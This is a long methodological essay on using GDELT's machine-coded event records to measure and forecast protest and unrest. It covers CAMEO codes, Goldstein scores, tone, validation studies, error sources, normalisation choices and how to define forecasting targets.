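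The class numbers are only labels, but Attinà, Carammia and Iacus (2022), in *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net*, used them as weights from 1 to 4 to reflect how likely an event was to lead to conflict. Sending aid (class 2) therefore got twice the weight of praising another government (class 1). After a reviewer objected, they conceded the point and suggested either swapping the first two weights or using only the two conflict classes.

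Public statements fit poorly into any four-way grouping. They are verbal, but their Goldstein score of zero makes them hard to count as cooperation, so the *cameo_codes* dictionary has a fifth category for them.

### The Goldstein scale

The political scientist Joshua Goldstein published the scale in 1992 for the older WEIS scheme, and Schrodt's list extends it to CAMEO. GDELT looks up the event code in a table of this kind and copies the score into the record, so the score adds no information beyond the code. The GDELT Project describes the score as the event type's theoretical effect on a country's stability.

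A demonstration scores −6.5 whether ten people attend or 100,000. Hunger strikes and labour strikes also score −6.5, while blockades and riots score −7.5. The average score for a set of protest records therefore depends only on the share that are blockades or riots. In *Hackathon*, a user of MongoDB's online forum posted an average of −6.59 for the protest records in one batch of GDELT data, which implies that about 9 per cent of them were blockades or riots.

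The scale is also cramped at the hostile end. Gunfire, a car bomb and the detonation of a nuclear weapon all score −10.

Averaging the scores of all events creates another difficulty, because positive scores for cooperation cancel negative scores for conflict. A day with one riot (−7.5) and one round of negotiations (+7.0) has a mean of −0.25, about the same as a day on which officials only made statements. A researcher who keeps separate totals for positive and negative events can tell the two days apart.

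### Where coups fall

CAMEO has no code for a coup. The closest is 1724, for imposing a state of emergency or martial law, and its definition includes installing military rule. But the code also covers emergencies declared by civilian governments, and Schrodt and Yilmaz's example is a decree by a military government that already ruled Haiti. Reports of a coup are therefore likely to produce separate records of the events that make it up.

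| What a report might state | Likely code | Goldstein score |
|---|---|---|
| The army sends extra troops into the capital | 154, mobilise or increase armed forces | −7.2 |
| Soldiers seize the area around the palace | 192, occupy territory | −9.5 |
| Soldiers detain the president | 173, arrest or detain | −5.0 |
| The army declares martial law | 1724 | −5.0 |
| The army imposes a curfew | 1723 | −5.0 |
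| The president agrees to step down | 0831, accede to demands for a change of leadership | +5.0 |
| Neighbouring governments condemn the coup | 111, criticise or denounce | −2.0 |

The scores are a poor guide to how serious these events are. If soldiers detain a president, declare martial law, impose a curfew and force a resignation without firing a shot, the four records average −2.5, while one peaceful demonstration scores −6.5. The resignation counts as cooperation because it comes under "yield".

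Actor codes can narrow the search for coups. Records of Mali's military (MLIMIL) acting against Mali's government (MLIGOV) are stronger evidence of a coup than records of arrests in general. But searching by these codes will still return ordinary disputes between soldiers and ministers, and will miss coups that journalists attribute only to "gunmen". Forecasters therefore need a separate list of coups as their ground truth, and can use GDELT only for the events that precede them.

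### Mentions, articles and sources

GDELT raises three counts as it merges reports (NumMentions, NumArticles and NumSources), and these reflect media attention. The GDELT Project suggests using all three to judge an event's importance. It also recommends dividing them by the average for the period, because the amount of news in the database changes over time. For example, an event with ten mentions stands out more in a month when the average is two than in a month when the average is five.

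Article counts measure media attention, and no adjustment can make them measure the size of an event. A small sit-in near the offices of international news agencies can easily attract more articles than a large march in a remote province, and either may get almost no coverage if an earthquake happens the same day.

According to the ONS, the article count in GDELT 2.0 covers only the 15-minute update in which the event first appeared. If one agency reports a march at noon and 200 newspapers carry the story the next morning, the event row will show one article. The count therefore depends on how quickly outlets publish as well as how many do, and it isn't comparable with the historical counts, which include later coverage. The later articles are in the Mentions table.

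### Tone

AvgTone is the average tone of the articles that mention an event. Software counts the positive and negative words in each article and subtracts the percentage of negative words from the percentage of positive words. For example, a 500-word article with 10 positive words (2 per cent) and 30 negative words (6 per cent) has a tone of −4. The possible range is −100 to +100, but most articles fall between −10 and +10. In GDELT 2.0 the average, like the article count, covers only articles from the 15-minute update in which the event first appears.

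The GDELT Project groups its basic tone score with "bag of words" methods in *Comparing Classical Bag of Word and Neural Sentiment Algorithms*. These methods ignore word order, so "nobody was killed" can score as negative because it contains "killed".

GDELT measures tone across a whole article, not for each event in it. The project's codebook treats tone as a clue to an event's impact: a riot with a very negative tone was probably serious, and one with a slightly negative tone was probably minor. This is plausible on average, but a report on a cheerful march may score as negative because it mostly discusses the poverty that provoked the march. If an article yields five event records and no other article mentions those events, all five receive the same tone, even if one of them is a minister's offer of talks.

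The averages in *Hackathon* show that tone has little to do with whether an event was friendly. Events under "yield", which include ceasefires and prisoner releases, had a mean Goldstein score of +6.4 but a mean tone of −2.5. Articles about a ceasefire also discuss the war. Mean tone was −2.3 for public statements and −3.8 for protests.

### One day's records

Suppose that on one day in Peru 100,000 teachers march in Lima against an education bill, students riot over the same bill, and ten residents of a small town picket their mayor. Police arrest some of the students, and the education minister offers to meet the teachers. If one newspaper describes the march differently and the software fails to merge the reports, GDELT produces six records for these five events.

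| Event | Code | Goldstein score | NumMentions | NumArticles | AvgTone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' march | 1412 | −6.5 | 60 | 40 | −2.0 |
| Teachers' march, second record | 141 | −6.5 | 8 | 5 | −3.0 |
| Town picket | 141 | −6.5 | 2 | 1 | −5.0 |
| Student riot | 1452 | −7.5 | 30 | 20 | −7.0 |
| Arrests of students | 173 | −5.0 | 25 | 20 | −7.0 |
| Minister's offer to meet | 036 | +4.0 | 15 | 10 | −2.0 |

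The first four records have the root code 14, so the daily protest count is 4, although there were three protests. Their mentions total 100. Their mean Goldstein score is (−6.5 − 6.5 − 6.5 − 7.5) ÷ 4, or −6.75, and their mean tone is (−2 − 3 − 5 − 7) ÷ 4, or −4.25.

Other reasonable choices give different figures. Weighting each protest record by its number of articles gives an average tone of −3.6, because the mildly worded coverage of the big march counts for more. The mean Goldstein score across all six records is −4.67, which makes the day look calmer, mainly because of the minister's offer.

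If four small-town pickets take place the next day, with one record and two mentions each, the protest count is again 4. The mean Goldstein score moves only from −6.75 to −6.5. The fall in mentions from 100 to 8 is the only hint in these figures that 100,000 people are no longer protesting.

### PLOVER, the replacement for CAMEO

CAMEO's origins in mediation research show in its categories. It has eight codes for mediation, from appealing for it to halting it, and none for a coup. It is also repetitive, with ten codes for a change of leadership, depending on whether someone appeals for it, promises it, demands it, concedes it, refuses it or protests for it in one of five ways. A program has to choose among these codes, often based on a single verb phrase.

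*PLOVER* (Political Language Ontology for Verifiable Event Records), the Open Event Data Alliance's scheme behind POLECAT, stores an event's type, form and subject in separate fields instead of combining them in one number. Peixoto lists 16 event types in the POLECAT data, such as "protest", "coerce" and "assault". A second field, the mode, gives the form, such as a demonstration or an arrest, and a third gives the subject, or context, such as elections or health.

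A march against hospital closures would be coded 1412 in CAMEO, a demonstration for policy change, which doesn't specify the policy. In PLOVER it would be a protest in the form of a demonstration, with health as its context. This makes it easier to forecast protests about a particular issue. PLOVER has 16 event types, none of which is a coup. It has dropped public statements and investigations as event types, but it keeps a score from −10 to +10 and the four classes of cooperation and conflict.

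GDELT still uses CAMEO, and researchers continue to build on it. In 2026 the French research centre CEPII published a database of tensions between countries. It sorts news from 164 agencies into seven categories using GDELT's event codes and tone scores.

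## How accurate the event records are

Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) traced GDELT's protest records back to the news articles and estimated, in *Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events*, that only about one in five corresponds to a distinct, real protest. Other researchers have compared GDELT's totals with those of other datasets and found anything from close agreement to very little. A forecaster also needs to know whether the errors stay the same from week to week, because a steady error does less harm than one that grows whenever a country is in the news.

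### Checking records against the articles

Wang and colleagues retrieved the articles behind 344,481 of GDELT's 431,549 protest records from April 2013, when it began to list web addresses, to 2 July 2014. They removed duplicates and records whose articles, based on keywords and dates, did not seem to describe a protest at the recorded time, which left 113,932 records. A machine-learning program classified 49.5 per cent of these as referring to actual protests, roughly the same share as people found when they read 1,000 records.

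After all these steps, 21 per cent of the working web addresses led to a true protest. Some of the other 79 per cent described a real protest that had already been counted. Others described planned protests, which are errors in a list of past events but could be useful to a forecaster. The published counts give 16 per cent instead of 21, since 49.5 per cent of 113,932 is about 56,400, out of a total of 344,481. The difference may be because many records shared an article, so that there were fewer web addresses than records.

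ICEWS did better. About 80 per cent of its protest records that passed the keyword filter referred to protests, and fewer than 20 per cent of its records were duplicates. The closest GDELT equivalent to the 80 per cent figure is 49.5 per cent, not 21 per cent. Wang and colleagues found similar problems in both datasets when they tested the other 19 root codes.

GDELT's records have not obviously become more accurate since it introduced machine translation. In *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues (2022) collected GDELT's 379,747 protest records for Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom from 2015 to 2020. Four coders read the available articles for a random sample of 1,000 and confirmed 448 of the records. They rejected a record if the event was not a protest, or if it happened in another place, at another time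 or not at all.

With a sample of that size, the true share is probably between 42 and 48 per cent. This is higher than 21 per cent partly because a second record of the same march could count as correct.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tried to train a program to recognise false records using GDELT's own fields, such as tone, Goldstein score and number of articles, but no version worked well enough. They had to download the articles, translate those not in English, and count words such as "rally" and "picket". With this extra information, the program reached 74 per cent precision and 83 per cent recall on test records. To keep the work manageable, they ran it only on events with at least eight articles, and people checked only the most widely reported of the records it accepted.

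| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| All protest records for the six countries | 379,747 |
| At least eight articles | about 146,500 |
| Accepted by the program | 91,721 |
| In the top 5 per cent by number of articles | 6,190 |
| Confirmed by human coders | 3,564 |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the records made the final list. Most of the others were excluded because too few articles mentioned them, not because anyone judged them false. If the random sample is representative, about 170,000 of the original records referred to real protests, and the final list contains 2 per cent of those. That was acceptable for a survey about major protests, but it would leave a forecaster with very little data on smaller ones.

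The coders confirmed 57.6 per cent of the 6,190 widely reported records (the paper prints 58.5), well below the 74 per cent precision on the test records. Keeping only events with many articles may therefore improve accuracy less than researchers expect.

### How far the datasets agree

Researchers can read articles to check whether GDELT's records are true, but they need to compare its totals with another dataset to learn how many protests it misses. The table gives correlations between protest counts, where 1 means two series rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

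| Datasets | Place | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT and ICEWS | Egypt, 2011–12 | 0.84 |
| GDELT and Dynamics of Collective Action | United States | 0.80 |
| GDELT and ICEWS | Latin America | 0.317 |
| ICEWS and the Gold Standard Report | Latin America | 0.229 |
| GDELT and the Gold Standard Report | Latin America | 0.222 |

The Latin American figures are averages from Wang and colleagues. The Egyptian figure comes from a 2013 comparison of daily counts by Michael Ward and five colleagues. Claassen and Gibson calculated the American figure in 2016, using a hand-coded list of protests reported in the *New York Times*. It is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the values and so gives less weight to extreme ones. Hoffmann and colleagues report both the Egyptian and American figures.

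The two high figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look. The *New York Times* is one of GDELT's sources, so the American comparison mostly tests whether software and people code similar news in similar ways. The Egyptian comparison is between two automated datasets that draw on similar news, during a period when the international press was covering the country closely. Their agreement shows that both datasets reflect the same coverage, but not that either had the right number of protests.

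In *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* (Predictive Heuristics, 2013), Ward's group compared the two datasets' records of protests in Egypt and Turkey and fighting in Syria. They concluded that GDELT overstated the number of events "by a substantial margin", while ICEWS missed some. Human coders agreed with about 75 per cent of ICEWS's events. GDELT's totals grew with the volume of news, but ICEWS's stayed fairly stable even as its collection of stories expanded.

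Surprisingly, ICEWS was barely closer to the Gold Standard Report in the table than GDELT was, although far more of its protest records were real. This suggests that false records are not the main reason both systems agree poorly with the report. MITRE's coders read local Latin American newspapers as well as international news agencies, so they probably listed many small protests that never reached either automated system.

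Agreement was also poor with the Social, Political and Economic Event Database (SPEED), a University of Illinois project in which people code events with help from software. GDELT and SPEED recorded a protest on the same day 17.2 per cent of the time, and ICEWS and SPEED did so 10.3 per cent of the time. But the correlations in Latin America improved when Wang and colleagues used weekly or monthly totals instead of daily ones, and when protests surged. For example, both GDELT and ICEWS captured the wave of protests that began in Venezuela in January 2014.

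Hand-coded datasets also disagree with each other, usually because they define events differently. For Mexico in 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths, while the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) event dataset recorded 28. UCDP requires an identified group, and much of the killing was done by gangs that journalists could not name or were afraid to name. A low correlation between GDELT and a hand-coded list may therefore reflect different definitions as well as errors in GDELT. But users can predict what UCDP will leave out by reading its rules, while GDELT's errors, such as counting a "war of words" as a war, don't follow from a deliberate definition.

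### Where the errors come from

Some errors are random and matter less as a researcher adds up more records. Suppose a country gets an average of 30 false protest records a week, each independent of the others. The weekly number will typically vary by about 5.5 (the square root of 30), or 18 per cent of the average. Over four weeks, the average is 120 and the typical variation is 11, or 9 per cent. Errors that rise with media attention do not cancel out in this way, because a month of heavy coverage inflates the count in every week of that month.

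**Repeated reports** increase with media attention, because an event that many outlets describe differently produces many rows. In 2014 the data journalism site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to argue that kidnappings in Nigeria were increasing. Boko Haram had just abducted the schoolgirls of Chibok, and conflicting reports of that one attack had produced hundreds of kidnapping records. The site later apologised for the article. In February that year, the blog Bad Hessian had published Alex Hanna's check of GDELT against hand-coded protests. In May it ran a post headed "It is time to get rid of the E in GDELT", referring to the E that stands for "events".

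**Figurative language** causes errors that are closer to random noise, because such phrases appear all year round. The network scientist David Lazer, who worked on the *Science* study with Wang, gives the example of a candidate "protesting" a rival's comments (Singer, in *Study*, reports the interview). Politicians probably "protest" more during election campaigns, though, when real protests may also be more common. In other categories, GDELT recorded an American weather report about high winds as an attack with aerial weapons, and an article about the protection of cows in India as the use of military force.

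**Historical protests** are more troublesome because news reports usually put background in their later paragraphs, and GDELT codes those paragraphs too. *Noise in GDELT* (Beieler, 2013) separated events in the opening paragraph from those further down, using 364,492 records of protests in Egypt and Turkey and violence in Syria. John Beieler, who helped to build GDELT, suspected that sentences such as "over 10,000 have been killed over the past few months" caused some of the spikes among the later events. These errors increase with news coverage, because each new article about a crisis repeats its history. They can also make a wave of protests seem to last longer than it did, which would make the persistence baseline score better than it should.

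**Wrong locations** matter little for a national total unless GDELT assigns the event to the wrong country. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this happened often. GDELT had assigned many protests that took place in Hong Kong, a former British territory, to the United Kingdom. Hong Kong's mass protests came in 2019, so this error would have added a surge of unrelated events to the British series.

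GDELT's errors in locating events within countries are large enough to mislead. *Using machine-coded event data for the micro-level study of political violence* (2014) compared GDELT with two hand-coded datasets and found a "mediocre" overall correlation and major geographic bias at the local level. Hammond and Weidmann, who wrote the paper, advised researchers who study local conflict to wait for better location software. Part of the problem is that GDELT places so many events at the centre of a country. In Nigeria, this made kidnappings appear concentrated around the capital. ACLED's *Comparing Conflict Data* (2019) reported a similar effect in Yemen, where GDELT showed heavy fighting in the thinly populated middle of the country. ACLED produces a rival dataset and so has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check this point on a map.

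Location is difficult for other software too. In *Discovering Black Lives Matter Events in the United States*, Giorgi, Zavarella and colleagues (2021) tested several automated systems, though not GDELT, on 7,976 protests in May and June 2020. They divided the country into squares about 55 kilometres across. The best system's daily count of squares with a protest had a rank correlation of 0.745 with the true count. The best correlation for the number of protests in each square on each day was 0.210, though this was an ordinary correlation, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. A model that forecasts protests by city therefore has much less reliable data than one that forecasts them by country.

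**Missing local-language coverage** creates a bias between countries. Wang and colleagues found that the automated datasets agreed better with the other datasets for countries that the Western press covers more often, such as Brazil, and blamed the reliance on English-language news. GDELT's machine translation began after the period they studied and should have helped, but extra sources do not necessarily make coverage more even. In *Two Tales of the World*, Kwak and An compared GDELT with Event Registry, another news-monitoring service, and found that the two used very different sources but covered the same parts of the world to a similar extent. This bias does limited harm to a model of one country if coverage stays the same, but much more to a model that compares countries, because poorly covered places look calm.

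Events that no outlet reported cannot appear in GDELT, or in most hand-coded datasets, and UCDP warns that publicly available sources are likely to be "non-random" in the events they cover. Price and Gohdes (2014) point out in *Searching for Trends* that thousands of people will report one death in the centre of Kyiv, while ten deaths in Boda, in the Central African Republic, will probably go unnoticed. Even ACLED's list of Egyptian protests in 2012 and 2013 over-represents large, urban and violent protests compared with a list from local sources.

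Giorgi and colleagues' test shows how many protests a narrow set of sources can miss. No system found more than about 5 per cent of the Black Lives Matter protests. The sources were 5,347 *New York Times* articles and some 30 million tweets, but only around 32,000 of the tweets had a location, and no single newspaper could have reported nearly 8,000 protests in five weeks. GDELT draws on far more outlets, so it presumably misses fewer protests. Beieler expected it to make up for its many false records by missing fewer events than other datasets.

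Many GDELT records are also missing an actor. Weller and McCubbins found in *Raining on the Parade* that only 39 per cent of records identified both parties. In 1979, for instance, 26.4 per cent had no second actor and 14.4 per cent had neither actor. These gaps have little effect on protest totals, but they are a serious problem for anyone searching for soldiers who act against their own government.

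### The stable-errors defence

Many researchers accept that GDELT's totals are wrong but argue that the totals can still show change. If the software exaggerates the number of protests by the same amount every week, a rise in the total still means more protests. When Weller and McCubbins asked Kalev Leetaru about tone, he gave similar advice, telling them to ignore the absolute values and look at "change over time" or comparisons between countries. They replied that it was unclear why changes should be trustworthy if the values were not.

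The answer depends on what stays constant. The number of protest records in a week can be written as:

records = real protests × records per real protest + false records

The second term, records per real protest, depends on both missed events and duplicates. If GDELT misses half of all protests and records each of the others three times, it averages 1.5 records per protest. The table shows three imaginary weeks.

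| Week | Real protests | Records per protest | False records | Total records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 60 |
| Protests double | 40 | 1.5 | 30 | 90 |
| Media attention doubles | 20 | 3 | 60 | 120 |

If half of the recorded protests are errors, and real protests double while the number of errors stays the same, the total rises by half. The total then understates the increase but moves in the right direction, and a statistical model can correct for the scale. The total rises even more when media attention doubles but the number of protests doesn't, and a model would then falsely indicate a crisis.

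The defence can fail even if the percentage of false records is constant. Half of the records are false in both the ordinary week and the week of heavy attention, yet the second week has twice as many records. The defence holds only if the number of records per real protest and the number of false records both stay steady, or at least vary for reasons unrelated to politics. If a model covers several countries, these quantities must also be similar in all of them, or the model must estimate them separately for each country.

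Hoffmann and colleagues found that their program could not identify false records from GDELT's fields. They inferred that the errors were "not systematic" and that comparisons across time and place could still be reliable. This inference is too strong, because their result shows only that those fields did not separate true from false records in a sample of 1,000. The program did much better when it also had the text of the articles, so the errors did have a pattern. GDELT's recording of Hong Kong protests as British is also a systematic error, and it changed over time.

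The best direct evidence in GDELT's defence comes from the Arab Spring. The blog post *Machine coded events data and hand-coded data* (2014) divides the protest records for Egypt and the United Arab Emirates by all records for each country, to allow for sudden media interest. The share rises around the days of known large protests and at no other time. The version of the post on Political Violence at Glance adds that GDELT recorded protests in Egypt before 25 January 2011, when the mass demonstrations began and Western journalists turned their attention to the country.

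But GDELT also recorded protests almost every day in the Emirates, where there was very little unrest. If those records are mostly false and their number is steady, a model can learn to ignore them. They would still mislead a model that only distinguishes days with protests from days without, since nearly every day would count as a protest day. The Egyptian evidence is also limited, because large waves of protest are easy to see in any news source and can produce a high correlation by themselves, even if the series is useless in ordinary weeks. The weak daily correlations in Latin America suggest that GDELT's protest counts are often close to useless for tracking changes from day to day.

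Price and Gohdes, who estimate conflict deaths from incomplete lists, describe how reports can agree on a peak in violence but miss what led up to it. They plotted daily killings in the Syrian province of Tartus from four sources. All four show a sharp peak in May 2013, at the time of an alleged massacre. Three show few deaths otherwise, but the fourth shows violence rising steadily over the previous year. Price and Gohdes do not assume that the fourth is right, because its network of informants may have grown. A forecaster with only the other three would have had no warning, and even the fourth would not have shown whether the violence or only the reporting was increasing.

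Comparisons over long periods are especially doubtful. Wang and colleagues note that GDELT has added sources without fully documenting when or how, which makes spikes hard to interpret. The assumption that errors are stable is more plausible for one well-covered country over a few months than for many countries over decades. Weekly or monthly totals are also safer than daily ones. The most direct test of whether errors are stable would be to measure the number of records per real protest separately in quiet and busy periods, but none of these studies did this.

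A count that follows media attention may still help to forecast unrest. Journalists sometimes cover a country more because a crisis is developing, and the additional records would then be a useful warning even if the number of protests had not yet changed. To check this, a researcher would have to test the forecasts against a list of protests that does not depend on the same coverage.

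## Choosing and measuring the protests to be forecast

GDELT does not record whether a country had unrest in a given week, so a forecaster has to select the relevant records, reduce them to one number for each day or week, and decide how high that number must be for the period to count as unrest. Researchers who make these choices differently can get quite different forecasting targets from the same records.

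### Selecting and counting the records

The usual filter keeps records with the root code 14 whose action took place in the country of interest. GDELT's location fields use two-letter country codes from an old American standard, FIPS 10-4, which differ from ISO codes. In FIPS, NG is Niger and NI is Nigeria, so a researcher who selects NG expecting Nigeria will get records for Niger without any error message.

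The simplest measure is the number of rows left after filtering. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) counts distinct web addresses instead, because one news event can produce a row for each pair of actors and each event code.

| Article | Protest rows | Distinct addresses | Protests not already counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a teachers' march in Lima | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Another newspaper's report on the march, worded differently | 1 | 1 | 0 |
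| Round-up of protests in four other towns | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **8** | **3** | **5** |

Counting rows gives too many protests, while counting web addresses gives too few. The number of addresses measures coverage, and only incompletely, because the event table lists just one address per row. Keeping one record per city per day would give the right answer here, but it would merge two separate rallies held in Lima on the same day. It would also reduce all the records that GDELT places at the centre of a country to one a day.

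People who code protests by hand have the same difficulty. *News Coverage of Black Protests I* points out that journalists write about some events many times and sometimes cover several events in one article. Oliver, Hanna and Lim, in *Constructing Relational and Verifiable Protest Event Data*, propose keeping events and articles in separate, linked tables, with further links that group events into campaigns. GDELT partly does this, because its Mentions table links each event row to its articles, but it has no link between two rows that describe the same march.

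Any count a researcher chooses will mean different things in different countries. For 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026, Nemkova divided the number of distinct article URLs in GDELT's conflict and protest records by the number of events in ACLED. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9. With a threshold of 100 articles a week, a forecaster would almost never record unrest in Myanmar and would constantly record it in Israel, so forecasters usually compare each country with its own past.

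### Two corrections for the growth of the news

A country's past is not directly comparable with its present either, because GDELT now processes far more news than it once did. Researchers usually correct for this in one of two ways:

protest share = protest records ÷ all records in the same period

trailing ratio = protest records today ÷ average daily protest records over the previous 90 days

Either formula also works with mentions or articles in place of records. The corrections respond differently to the same changes.

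| Change | Protest share | Trailing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All coverage doubles, with the same mix of events | No change | Doubles, then returns to normal within 90 days |
| War breaks out and protests continue as before | Falls | No change |
| GDELT adds outlets that report more protests | Rises and stays higher | Rises, then returns to normal within 90 days |
| Protests double and stay at the new level | Rises and stays higher | Doubles, then returns to normal within 90 days |

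The share suits questions about how much protest there is, while the ratio suits questions about sudden increases. Neither measure distinguishes the last two rows of the table.

Missing data also distorts the ratio. If the event table lost the same 17 days in June 2025 as the Knowledge Graph, and a researcher treats those days as zeros, the 90-day average just afterwards is about 19 per cent too low. An ordinary day then appears 23 per cent above normal, whereas the share returns to normal as soon as the feed resumes.

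The GDELT Project's *Mapping Global Protest Trends 1979-2019 Through One Billion News Articles* uses an article-based version of the share, on the grounds that media attention is a rough guide to an event's importance. It describes the result as the percentage of coverage that mentioned at least one protest. However, the published query divides the total article count of all protest records by the total article count of all records. An article that yields one protest and three other events therefore adds one to the numerator and four to the denominator. If each of 100 articles yields four events, and 20 of the articles yield one protest each, the query returns 5 per cent instead of 20. The trend is still meaningful if the number of events per article stays constant, but a change in the software or in the length of articles could shift the trend.

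### Did the Arab Spring set off protests around the world?

In *Foreign Policy* in May 2014, Leetaru divided the number of protests each month by all events recorded that month and took a 12-month moving average, according to the long extract in The Dish's *Not Your Father's Global Uprising* (2014). This "protest intensity" rose sharply in January 2011 and stayed high for three years. Leetaru concluded that the Arab Spring had started a 25 per cent increase in protest worldwide, although protests had been more prevalent through most of the 1980s. He believed that dividing by all events corrected for the exponential growth of the media and for imperfect processing by software.

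Jay Ulfelder argued on his blog the following week that the division might not account for changes in the nature and mix of media coverage. In the invented figures below, general news outlets report more protests than business outlets do.

| | General outlets | Business outlets | Protest share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 protests in 1,000 records | 20 in 1,000 | 80 in 2,000, or 4% |
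| General outlets triple their output, with no change in protests | 180 in 3,000 | 20 in 1,000 | 200 in 4,000, or 5% |
| Protests become 25% more common, but business news grows faster | 225 in 3,000 | 175 in 7,000 | 400 in 10,000, or 4% |

In the second row, the share rises by exactly the 25 per cent that Leetaru reported, although neither type of outlet reports protests more often. In the third row, the proportion of protests rises by 25 per cent in both types of outlet, but the overall share doesn't change.

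Ulfelder's objection most weakens Leetaru's comparison with the 1980s, because a few large agencies supplied most of GDELT's news for that decade. Online news grew gradually, so its growth cannot easily explain a jump in a single month, but a quick shift in editors' priorities could. In its 2019 analysis, the GDELT Project conceded that it was unclear whether the elevated level after 2011 reflected more protest, more digital journalism or a period of greater media interest in unrest, much as a plane crash leads to more reporting on aviation.

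The obvious remedy, calculating the share separately for each outlet that GDELT covered throughout, is impossible for the 1980s because the historical files do not give web addresses. Even for recent years, it would not correct for a change in a newspaper's priorities. Ortiz, Myers and colleagues (2005) concluded from a review of research on newspaper data that selection biases are hard to correct because they vary between sources, times and places.

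Protest intensity nevertheless became evidence in policy debates. Carnegie Endowment's *The Complexities of Global Protests* (2015) cites it to show that protests had settled at a higher level than in the 1990s and 2000s. The paper says that electronic media may have been giving a false impression of the trend, and it also cites a survey that found 59 significant protests in 2006 and almost twice as many in the first half of 2013. Hoffmann and colleagues recount that *The Economist* reported in 2020, based on a think tank's analysis of GDELT, that protests had become "more widespread and more frequent".

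### From a series to a yes-or-no target

The simplest target is whether GDELT has at least one protest record for a country on a given day. In busy periods it usually does. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues (2015) used GDELT to measure protests in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa from November 2010 to December 2011. Their *Supplementary Materials for "Online Social Networks and Offline Protest"* report more than 120,000 protest records, or about 18 per country per day. Only a quarter of country-days had none, so a rule that always predicted a protest would have an F1 of 0.86.

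Forecasters therefore tend to look for unusually high numbers. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Social Unrest Events with Hidden Markov Models Using GDELT*, wanted to identify weeks with significant unrest in five Southeast Asian countries. Their rule has five steps:

1. Add up NumMentions for all of the day's records with root code 14.
2. Divide by the average daily total over the previous 90 days.
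3. Divide by the country's average value of that ratio in the training period, so that 1 is normal.
4. Take the average over seven days, from three days before the date to three days after.
5. Label the week positive if this average exceeds a threshold θ, where θ = 1 + 2.576 × the standard deviation of the daily values from step 3.

Suppose a country has had about 200 protest mentions a day for three months, and then has a week with daily counts of 150, 200, 300, 900, 1,200, 700 and 400. The week's average is 550, or 2.75 times the trailing mean (ignoring the small rise in that mean during the week). If the country's average ratio is 1.1, the result after step 3 is 2.5. The week is positive if the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives a threshold of 2.29, but negative if it is 0.8, which raises the threshold to 3.06. A country with more erratic coverage therefore needs a larger surge to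 be labeled positive.

The 90-day average also makes the rule better at detecting the start of unrest than its continuation. If mentions jump from 100 to 400 a day and stay there, the ratio is 4 on the first day, 2 after 30 days and 1 after 90, because the unrest itself raises the average. If mentions then return to 100, the ratio falls to 0.25, and a new protest that doubles them raises it only to 0.5.

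Qiao and colleagues inspected the results and judged that the labels reflected real events well, but their notes on the ten highest peaks in Thailand give some reason for doubt. The January 2003 peak comes from a demonstration against plans to disband the professional rugby team of Connacht, in Ireland. The December 2015 peak comes from a protest outside the Thai embassy in Myanmar. Two more peaks coincide with the coups of 2006 and 2014. The counts are also small enough for one widely reported event to affect them. Cambodia, for example, averaged about 480 protest events a year, or little more than one a day.

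### Can the printed rule produce the reported labels?

Under Cantelli's inequality, at most 1 ÷ (1 + *k*²) of any set of values can be *k* or more standard deviations above the mean. For *k* = 2.576, the limit is 13.1 per cent. The rule compares weekly averages with a threshold based on daily values, but the limit still holds because weekly averages cannot vary more than the daily values that make them up. In a training period of 666 weeks, no more than 87 can be positive.

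| Country | Positive training weeks (of 666) | Share | Positive test weeks (of 112) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 95 | 14.3% | 12 | 10.7% |
| Cambodia | 88 | 13.2% | 7 | 6.3% |
| Philippines | 85 | 12.8% | 9 | 8.0% |
| Indonesia | 83 | 12.5% | 7 | 6.3% |
| Malaysia | 78 | 11.7% | 8 | 7.1% |

Thailand has eight more positive weeks than the rule allows. Cambodia has only one too many, possibly because the training period ends with an incomplete week.

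The other three countries are within the limit but suspiciously close to it. A series can reach 13.1 per cent only if all its positive weeks have the same value, exactly at the threshold, and all its other weeks share one lower value. Real protest series have peaks of very different heights. A few huge peaks raise the standard deviation and therefore the threshold, so fewer weeks qualify. If the values were normally distributed, only about three weeks in 666 would be positive.

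Qiao and colleagues probably used a somewhat different rule from the one they published. They may have labelled a calendar week positive if the moving average crossed the threshold on any of its seven days, which could push the share of positive weeks above 13.1 per cent. They may also have used a smaller multiplier. They call the threshold the upper bound of a 99 per cent confidence interval, but an interval for the mean would use the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of days. That would put the threshold barely above 1 and probably label far more weeks positive than the table shows.

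The paper also has a smaller discrepancy in the overall share of positive weeks, which it gives as about 11.5 per cent, although its figures for the training and test periods add up to 472 of 3,890, or 12.1 per cent. Anyone who follows the printed rule will probably get far fewer positive weeks, and so a different and harder forecasting problem.

### Which list counts as the truth?

Qiao and colleagues wrote that they used GDELT as their ground truth because no public list existed for predicting social unrest. ICEWS had in fact been public since 2015, though none of the main alternatives to GDELT is ideal.

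| List | Coded by | Coverage | Main drawback as ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | Software | World, from 1979 | The model's inputs come from the same records |
| ICEWS | Software | World, until April 2023 | Similar news and the same coding scheme |
| ACLED | People | Africa from 1997, other regions later | Many events enter the list late |
| Gold Standard Report | People | Latin America | Closed to the public |

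ICEWS has far fewer false protest records than GDELT, so it is the better of the two automated lists. However, a surge of international media interest can raise the counts in both.

ACLED adds some events to its dataset late, which matters for anyone who forecasts in real time. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, downloaded the dataset every week from June 2024 to June 2025 and recorded when each African event first appeared. More than half appeared within two weeks, but the week beginning 17 June 2024 had 445 events in the version of 30 June and 870 in the version of late December. If "unrest" meant more than 600 events, that week would have changed from negative to positive between the two versions. Protests entered the data faster than most other events, and delays were longer in electoral autocracies than in democracies.

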